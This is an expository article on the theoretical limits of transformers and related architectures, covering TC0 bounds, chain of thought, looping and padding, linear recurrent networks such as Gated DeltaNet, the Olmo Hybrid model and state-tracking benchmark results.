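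The bound also rules out computing the permanent of a matrix with certainty. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent is not in log-time-uniform TC0. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* could exclude the permanent only under an unproved assumption, because its circuits were uniform in the weaker, log-memory sense. Merrill and Sabharwal's move to log-time uniformity removed the assumption.

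Neither result is very surprising, since no one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for either problem. It is more interesting to exclude problems that ordinary computers solve quickly, but those exclusions depend on conjectures.

In 2024, Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved a different kind of limit for decoders, the transformers that generate text and cannot attend to later positions. The task is to apply L functions one after another, given a list of each function's values. For L = 2, for example, the task could be to find the mother of Anna's teacher from a list of teachers and a list of mothers. They showed that a decoder with L layers can do this without chain of thought only if its width grows at least as fast as some fixed power of n. Width here means the number of heads times the vector length times the number of bits per entry.

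This theorem does not rely on a conjecture, but it does not place any problem outside TC0. For a fixed L, a threshold circuit can perform the L look-ups in constant depth, and the problem becomes much easier for a decoder with one more layer. The theorem therefore gives a separate hard problem for each depth and does not show that any single problem is hard at every fixed depth.

Extending the result to encoders, where every position can attend to every other, would be much harder. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that such an extension would imply new limits on constant-depth circuits of symmetric gates, whose output depends only on how many of their inputs are 1. Threshold gates are symmetric, and the method of random restriction does not work on them.

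### Where the conjectures stand in December 2026

Whether TC0 equals P was still open as of Kolaitis and Sengupta's August survey, but many other open problems have been solved since then. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow published a selection from them, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). Its index of results in theoretical computer science lists no separation of TC0 from NC1, L or P. One entry proves that random choices do not help machines with logarithmic memory, but this does not settle whether L is larger than TC0. Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that none of the results brought P versus NP closer to a solution.

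Later that month, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic form of propositional satisfiability, needs time exponential in the number of variables. The new algorithm still takes more than polynomial time, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), so it does not affect the conjectures about TC0. But it shows that a widely believed conjecture can be false.

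The closest result came in November, when Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that the permanent needs more than polynomially many gates in algebraic circuits, which can only add and multiply. Threshold circuits can also manipulate the individual bits of a number, so algebraic circuits may be much weaker. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the theorem does not imply the corresponding statement for Boolean circuits and provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. The Boolean statement would place the permanent outside even non-uniform TC0.

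None of these results separates TC0 from L, P or NP, so the exclusions in the table remain conditional. If someone proved that TC0 equals P, Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem would still be true, but it would no longer rule out any problem in P.

### Long inputs, exact answers and worst cases

Even an exclusion that is certain applies only to long enough inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that a transformer may easily solve any of these problems when n is small, and their theorem does not specify where the difficulty begins. This matters because a constant depth can still be large. A parallel method that needs log₂ n rounds takes about 20 rounds for a million tokens, and many models have more than 20 layers. The difference between constant and logarithmic depth might therefore appear only at lengths that nobody uses.

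Merrill and Sabharwal reply that the limits must eventually appear, since fixed precision makes real transformers even weaker on very long inputs. They agree that an analysis for small n is missing and would bring the theory closer to practice.

The bound concerns exact answers, so a transformer that finds nearly optimal solutions, or estimates a permanent to within a few percent, does not contradict it. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the limits often extend to approximate solutions, because complexity theorists have proved that some problems are hard even to approximate. This has to be checked for each problem.

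Finally, one wrong answer at each length is enough for a network to fail to recognise a language, so a network could meet the bound and still be right almost always. For example, nearly all random formulas with three variables in every clause and ten times as many clauses as variables are unsatisfiable. A network that always answers "no" is almost never wrong on them, even though it has not solved satisfiability. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe moving from worst-case theorems to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge for the field.

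## What changes with more steps, more layers or a different architecture?

The task is to find the final order of five objects in a row after a list of n instructions, each of which rearranges them. Starting from ABCDE, swapping the first two objects gives BACDE, and then moving the first object to the end gives ACDEB. Applying the same two instructions in the opposite order gives CBDEA, so counting how often each instruction occurs is not enough to find the final order.

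Five objects have 120 possible orders, so an automaton with 120 states can track their order as they are rearranged. But this task is NC1-complete, so no fixed-depth transformer can do it if TC0 and NC1 differ. A theorem in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) implies that a fixed-depth transformer with averaging attention and log precision can do the task for four objects or fewer.

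A person could write down the new order after each instruction, which takes n short notes. A team could work faster because two consecutive rearrangements can be combined into one. The team would combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for n = 1,024. Chain of thought lets a transformer write the notes, and additional layers let it carry out the rounds.

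### How much chain of thought helps

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the expressive power a transformer gains from chain of thought depends on how the number of intermediate tokens it writes grows with the input length n.

| Tokens written before the answer | What transformers can do | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| O(log n) | no known gain | TC0 |
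| O(n) | recognise every regular language | context-sensitive languages |
| polynomial in n | solve every problem in P | P |

A transformer needs only n tokens to track the order of the five objects. Each token represents the current order. The transformer uses attention to retrieve the next instruction from the input, then computes the next order from that instruction and the latest token. The same method works for any finite automaton.

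A logarithmic number of chain-of-thought tokens adds little. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with this many tokens stay within L, and in 2024 Li, Liu and colleagues gave a tighter limit, TC0. The tokens add little because there are so few possible chains. With a vocabulary of two tokens and n = 1,024, there are only 1,024 chains of log₂ n = 10 tokens. A threshold circuit can check all of them in parallel, find the one the transformer would write, and read off its answer.

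The other limits come from simulating the transformer on an ordinary machine. If the input has n tokens and the transformer writes t more, the machine runs the network n + t times, and each run attends to at most n + t positions. This takes about (n + t)² operations on short numbers, which is polynomial in n if t is. To save memory, the machine can store only the written tokens and recompute everything else, so it needs about t + log n bits. If t grows linearly with n, so does the memory, and a machine with linear memory can recognise only context-sensitive languages, the level above context-free languages in the Chomsky hierarchy.

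The result for polynomially many tokens was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. It means that transformers with chain of thought can solve Horn satisfiability and the other P-complete problems. But a polynomial number of tokens can be large. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for deciding whether a directed graph has a path between two nodes takes on the order of n² tokens, or about a million for an input of length 1,000. They concede that running a large model for so many steps is probably impractical.

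### Simulating a Turing machine with attention

The proof that transformers can solve everything in P simulates a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape through a head that moves one cell at a time. Each written token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which the head moved. No token contains the whole tape, so the transformer has to work out what is in the current cell. Suppose the first three steps are these:

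| Step | Head position | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | x | right |
| 2 | 1 | y | right |
| 3 | 2 | z | left |

The moves add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the head is at position 1. The last step at that position was step 2, which wrote y, so the cell contains y. The feed-forward network then applies the machine's rule for the current state and the symbol y, and the transformer outputs the result as the next token.

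Attention computes averages rather than sums, so at token i the transformer obtains the head position h only as the fraction h/i, and the same position gives different values at different tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation. They form the vector (h/i, 1/i, −h/i, −1/i) and rescale it to length 1, which cancels i and leaves a result that depends only on h. Two such vectors have a dot product of exactly 1 if the positions are equal and less than 1 otherwise. For positions 1 and 2 it is about 0.95. An attention head that selects the highest score therefore finds the earlier steps at the same position, and a small extra term in the score makes it choose the latest of them.

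This construction assumes averaging attention. It also requires each token to attend only to earlier tokens and not to itself, because otherwise the search for a matching position would find the current token. Finally, it assumes that each layer can apply layer normalisation to a chosen part of its input vector, whereas standard transformers normalise the whole vector. Merrill and Sabharwal added this last assumption after David Chiang pointed out that an earlier version of their proof didn't match the standard design. The upper limits in the table hold without these assumptions. Pérez and colleagues' 2019 proof assumed special position encodings and no layer normalisation.

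### Ordinary programs instead of Turing machines

A Turing machine is a poor model of how programs run, because it must move its head across the tape to reach a distant memory cell. Sorting n items takes about n log n steps on an ordinary computer but up to n² log n on a Turing machine. In general, a chain of thought that simulates a Turing machine can need on the order of t² tokens to run a program with t steps.

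Li, Svete and colleagues reduced this in 2026 to about t log² t tokens, or t log t for programs without multiplication or division. Ignoring constant factors, a program with a million steps would need about 400 million tokens, or 20 million without those operations, instead of a trillion. The chain of thought records changes to memory. Whenever the program stores a value, the model writes the address and the value in binary, and to read an address it attends to the latest entry for it. Writing a number of about log t bits takes about log t tokens, so no method that writes out every value can do much better.

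The team proved this for three kinds of model, none of them a standard transformer. One has vectors that get wider as the input grows, another passes vectors instead of words from one step to the next, and the third has an added recurrent layer. A transformer of fixed width stores an address as a rescaled vector like the one in the Turing machine proof, and nobody knows how it could efficiently convert this vector into binary digits and back. We therefore don't yet know whether standard transformers can run ordinary programs this efficiently.

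### Logarithmic depth

Chain of thought is slow because the model must finish each token before it starts the next. Looping instead applies the same block of layers repeatedly. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) used the pairwise method from the permutation example to prove that about log n repetitions are enough to recognise any regular language. Their block has eight layers, and nine more layers follow the last repetition, so 1,024 instructions take ten repetitions and 8 × 10 + 9 = 89 layers in total. With chain of thought, a 32-layer model that wrote 1,024 notes would go through all its layers more than a thousand times.

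Most of the block computes which positions should combine their results in the current round. The same weights must do this in every round, so the transformer must be able to divide position numbers, which Merrill and Sabharwal achieve with a few attention layers. If every layer can have its own weights, the total number of layers falls to 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5, or 45 for 1,024 instructions.

The formula also implies that a 32-layer transformer can recognise any given regular language on strings of up to 64 symbols, and that an 80-layer transformer can do so on strings of up to 262,144.

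A transformer with logarithmic depth can also solve graph connectivity. Each round doubles the length of the paths it can detect. For example, node i can reach node j within eight steps if i can reach some node k within four steps and k can reach j within four. Each round takes two layers, and 32 layers are enough for 128 nodes and 80 for about two billion. The method also needs n³ padding tokens, one for every combination of i, k and j. That is about two million tokens for 128 nodes and about 10²⁸ for two billion, so the practical obstacle for large graphs is padding rather than depth.

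Each round of layers updates every position, while each written token adds only one symbol, so ten rounds can do things that ten tokens can't. Widening the model doesn't help much, since a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC0 even with polynomial width. Looping the layers also has limits. No number of rounds polynomial in log n is enough for P-complete problems unless P equals NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve in that many rounds.

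Merrill and Sabharwal tested the prediction by training ordinary transformers to track five objects under the 60 even permutations, which are just as hard as all 120. They trained on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 permutations and measured how far into a sequence the best model of each size stayed at least 95% accurate. With the width fixed at 512 and between 6 and 24 layers, the results followed the line

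layers = 4.8 log₂(length) − 15.8.

Doubling the length took about five more layers, close to the four in the proof. The line gives a length of about 310 for 24 layers, far more than the 16 that the proof guarantees for every regular language. With six layers, doubling the width added only about seven permutations to the length. That estimate comes from only four widths, but the effect is much smaller than that of adding layers.

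### What padding adds

Padding tokens carry no information, but the transformer can use their positions for intermediate results. Unlike a chain of thought, padding tokens are known in advance, so the model can process them in parallel. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many padding tokens recognise exactly the languages in uniform TC0. Researchers already knew that these transformers can't recognise languages outside this class, but not whether they could recognise every language in it.

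The proof uses first-order logic with majority quantifiers. If a sentence has three variables and the input has length 10, there are 10³ = 1,000 ways to assign positions to the variables, and each assignment gets its own padding token. At each token, the transformer evaluates the parts of the sentence for that assignment, starting with the innermost. Each level of nesting takes one layer, and the transformer evaluates quantifiers by attending to the relevant tokens.

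Looping a transformer's layers more times extends the range of problems it can solve. With about (log n)^d repetitions and polynomial padding, transformers recognise exactly TC^d, which is defined like TC0 but allows circuits of depth O((log n)^d). Together, the classes for all d make up NC.

The amount of padding can be impractical. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, showed that on the order of log n rounds of looping and about n⁶ padding tokens are enough to recognize any context-free language. For a string of 100 symbols, that is about 10¹² tokens. For grammars that allow at most one analysis of each string, about n³ tokens are enough, or a million for the same string, but the number of rounds rises to about log² n.

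These exact results let researchers ask which features of the idealised transformer matter. Svete and colleagues found that, given enough padding, depth and numerical precision do. At fixed depth, a constant number of bits per number gives AC0, and a logarithmic number gives TC0. More bits than that add no power, and neither does more width once each position has about log n bits in total, which is enough to tell the positions apart. Softmax and averaging attention are also equally powerful, which is reassuring because most constructions use averaging while real models use softmax. However, the equivalence allows softmax to become sharper as inputs get longer. It is still unknown whether softmax can imitate averaging with one setting for all lengths.

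### The parallelism tradeoff

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal conjectured that any architecture as parallel as the transformer has similar limits. Parallelism makes it practical to train on trillions of words, so models trained at that scale might be unable to avoid those limits. Merrill and Sabharwal also suggested that the limits may help learning.

Recurrent networks provide a test. Older ones compute each state from the previous state with a nonlinear function and have to process tokens in order. Newer designs use a linear update,

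Sₜ = AₜSₜ₋₁ + bₜ,

where S is the state and the matrix A and the term b depend on the current token. Two linear updates in a row amount to one, so a parallel computer can combine them in pairs, as with the permutations.

At first this seemed to support the conjecture. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that Mamba and similar linear models also stay in TC0. Although these models carry a state from token to token, they can't track the five objects if TC0 and NC1 differ. The cause is the restricted form of A, which is diagonal in Mamba. The product of diagonal matrices doesn't depend on their order, but the result of a sequence of permutations does.

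Newer linear networks, such as DeltaNet and RWKV-7, allow slightly richer matrices. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* shows that they can solve NC1-complete problems, and some that are probably harder, with little loss of parallelism. The paper compares parallelism by the depth of circuits whose gates have two inputs, which are closer to real hardware. A transformer needs depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length, which is 16 to 20 for inputs of 64,000 to a million tokens. The richer linear networks need about three times that depth. Nonlinear networks can solve L-complete problems, but they probably need depth proportional to the square of the logarithm, which is 256 to 400.

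Assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ, an architecture can therefore be almost as parallel as the transformer and still solve problems that a fixed-depth transformer can't, so the conjecture was too pessimistic. The tradeoff between parallelism and expressive power reappears between linear and nonlinear recurrent networks. Experiments in the same paper are consistent with this. Only nonlinear networks did well on an L-complete version of graph connectivity. Both they and the richer linear networks learned to multiply long sequences of matrices, but transformers and Mamba did not.

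### Olmo Hybrid

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues tested whether this extra power helps a real language model. They started from Olmo 3 7B, Ai2's open transformer, and replaced three of every four attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a linear recurrent layer. The remaining attention layers compensate for the recurrent layers' fixed-size state, which can't store a long text word for word.

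Leaving out a factor that lets old information fade, Gated DeltaNet multiplies its state by I − 2βkkᵀ, where k is a vector of length 1 and β is between 0 and 1. If β is close to 1 and k = (1, −1)/√2, this matrix is approximately

(0 1; 1 0),

which swaps two entries of the state. Any permutation is a series of such swaps. The original Gated DeltaNet lacks the factor 2, so the same k would replace both entries by their average and lose track of which was which. Other large hybrid models, including Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, use the version without the factor.

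The hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters and Olmo 3 has 6.8 billion. Both were pretrained on about 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens, and its prediction loss on web text with 35% fewer. The table gives scores after mid-training, a further stage on selected data, except in the last row, which gives scores after additional training on long texts.

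| Test | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Science and engineering, multiple choice | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| General question answering | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| RULER, a long-context test, at 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 76.9 |

The hybrid's RULER score rises to 85.0 with a newer method of adapting the model to long texts, but Olmo 3 did not use that method. The mid-training scores are not perfectly comparable either, because the team also doubled the batch size and used a slightly different data mixture. The pretraining results are a cleaner comparison and are more mixed. The hybrid was ahead on mathematics and multiple-choice questions but behind on code (17.1 against 19.6) and general question answering.

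The reduction in training tokens is evidence against the idea that the transformer's limit helps learning. It doesn't show that state tracking caused the improvement, since a test like MMLU hardly requires state tracking and the two kinds of layer differ in other ways.

### State tracking in current models

StateBench, the benchmark introduced in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, tests state tracking directly. A model reads a list of assignments to variables and must give their final values. There are four levels of difficulty:

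| Level | Typical instruction |
|---|---|
| r-trivial | set x to 4 and never change it |
| aperiodic | set x to 4, later set it to 2 |
| soluble | add 5 to x, modulo a fixed number |
| general | swap x and y |

Tracking swaps among five or more variables includes the permutation problem. A fixed-depth transformer with averaging attention and log precision can handle all the other levels.

The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on lists of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on lists of up to 64,000. Gated DeltaNet handled even the longest lists at the three easier levels. At the general level, the version with the factor 2 worked up to about ten times the training length, while the version without it failed on lists longer than those in training. Transformers didn't fully learn the general level even at the training lengths, as the theory predicts. They also failed on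 longer lists at the easier levels, which the theory doesn't predict.

Ordinary pretraining didn't bring out the hybrid's advantage. Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid both scored no better than chance on the general level at every length, even though the hybrid could solve it with suitable weights.

Four recent commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did well on the two easiest levels. On the soluble and general levels, their accuracy fell to chance once inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The TC0 bound can't explain this by itself, because it doesn't apply to models that write out their reasoning, and soluble tasks don't require anything beyond TC0. A model could solve all four levels by writing down the variables after every assignment, but it would have to do so thousands of times without a mistake. The paper doesn't specify how much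 reasoning text the models could produce.
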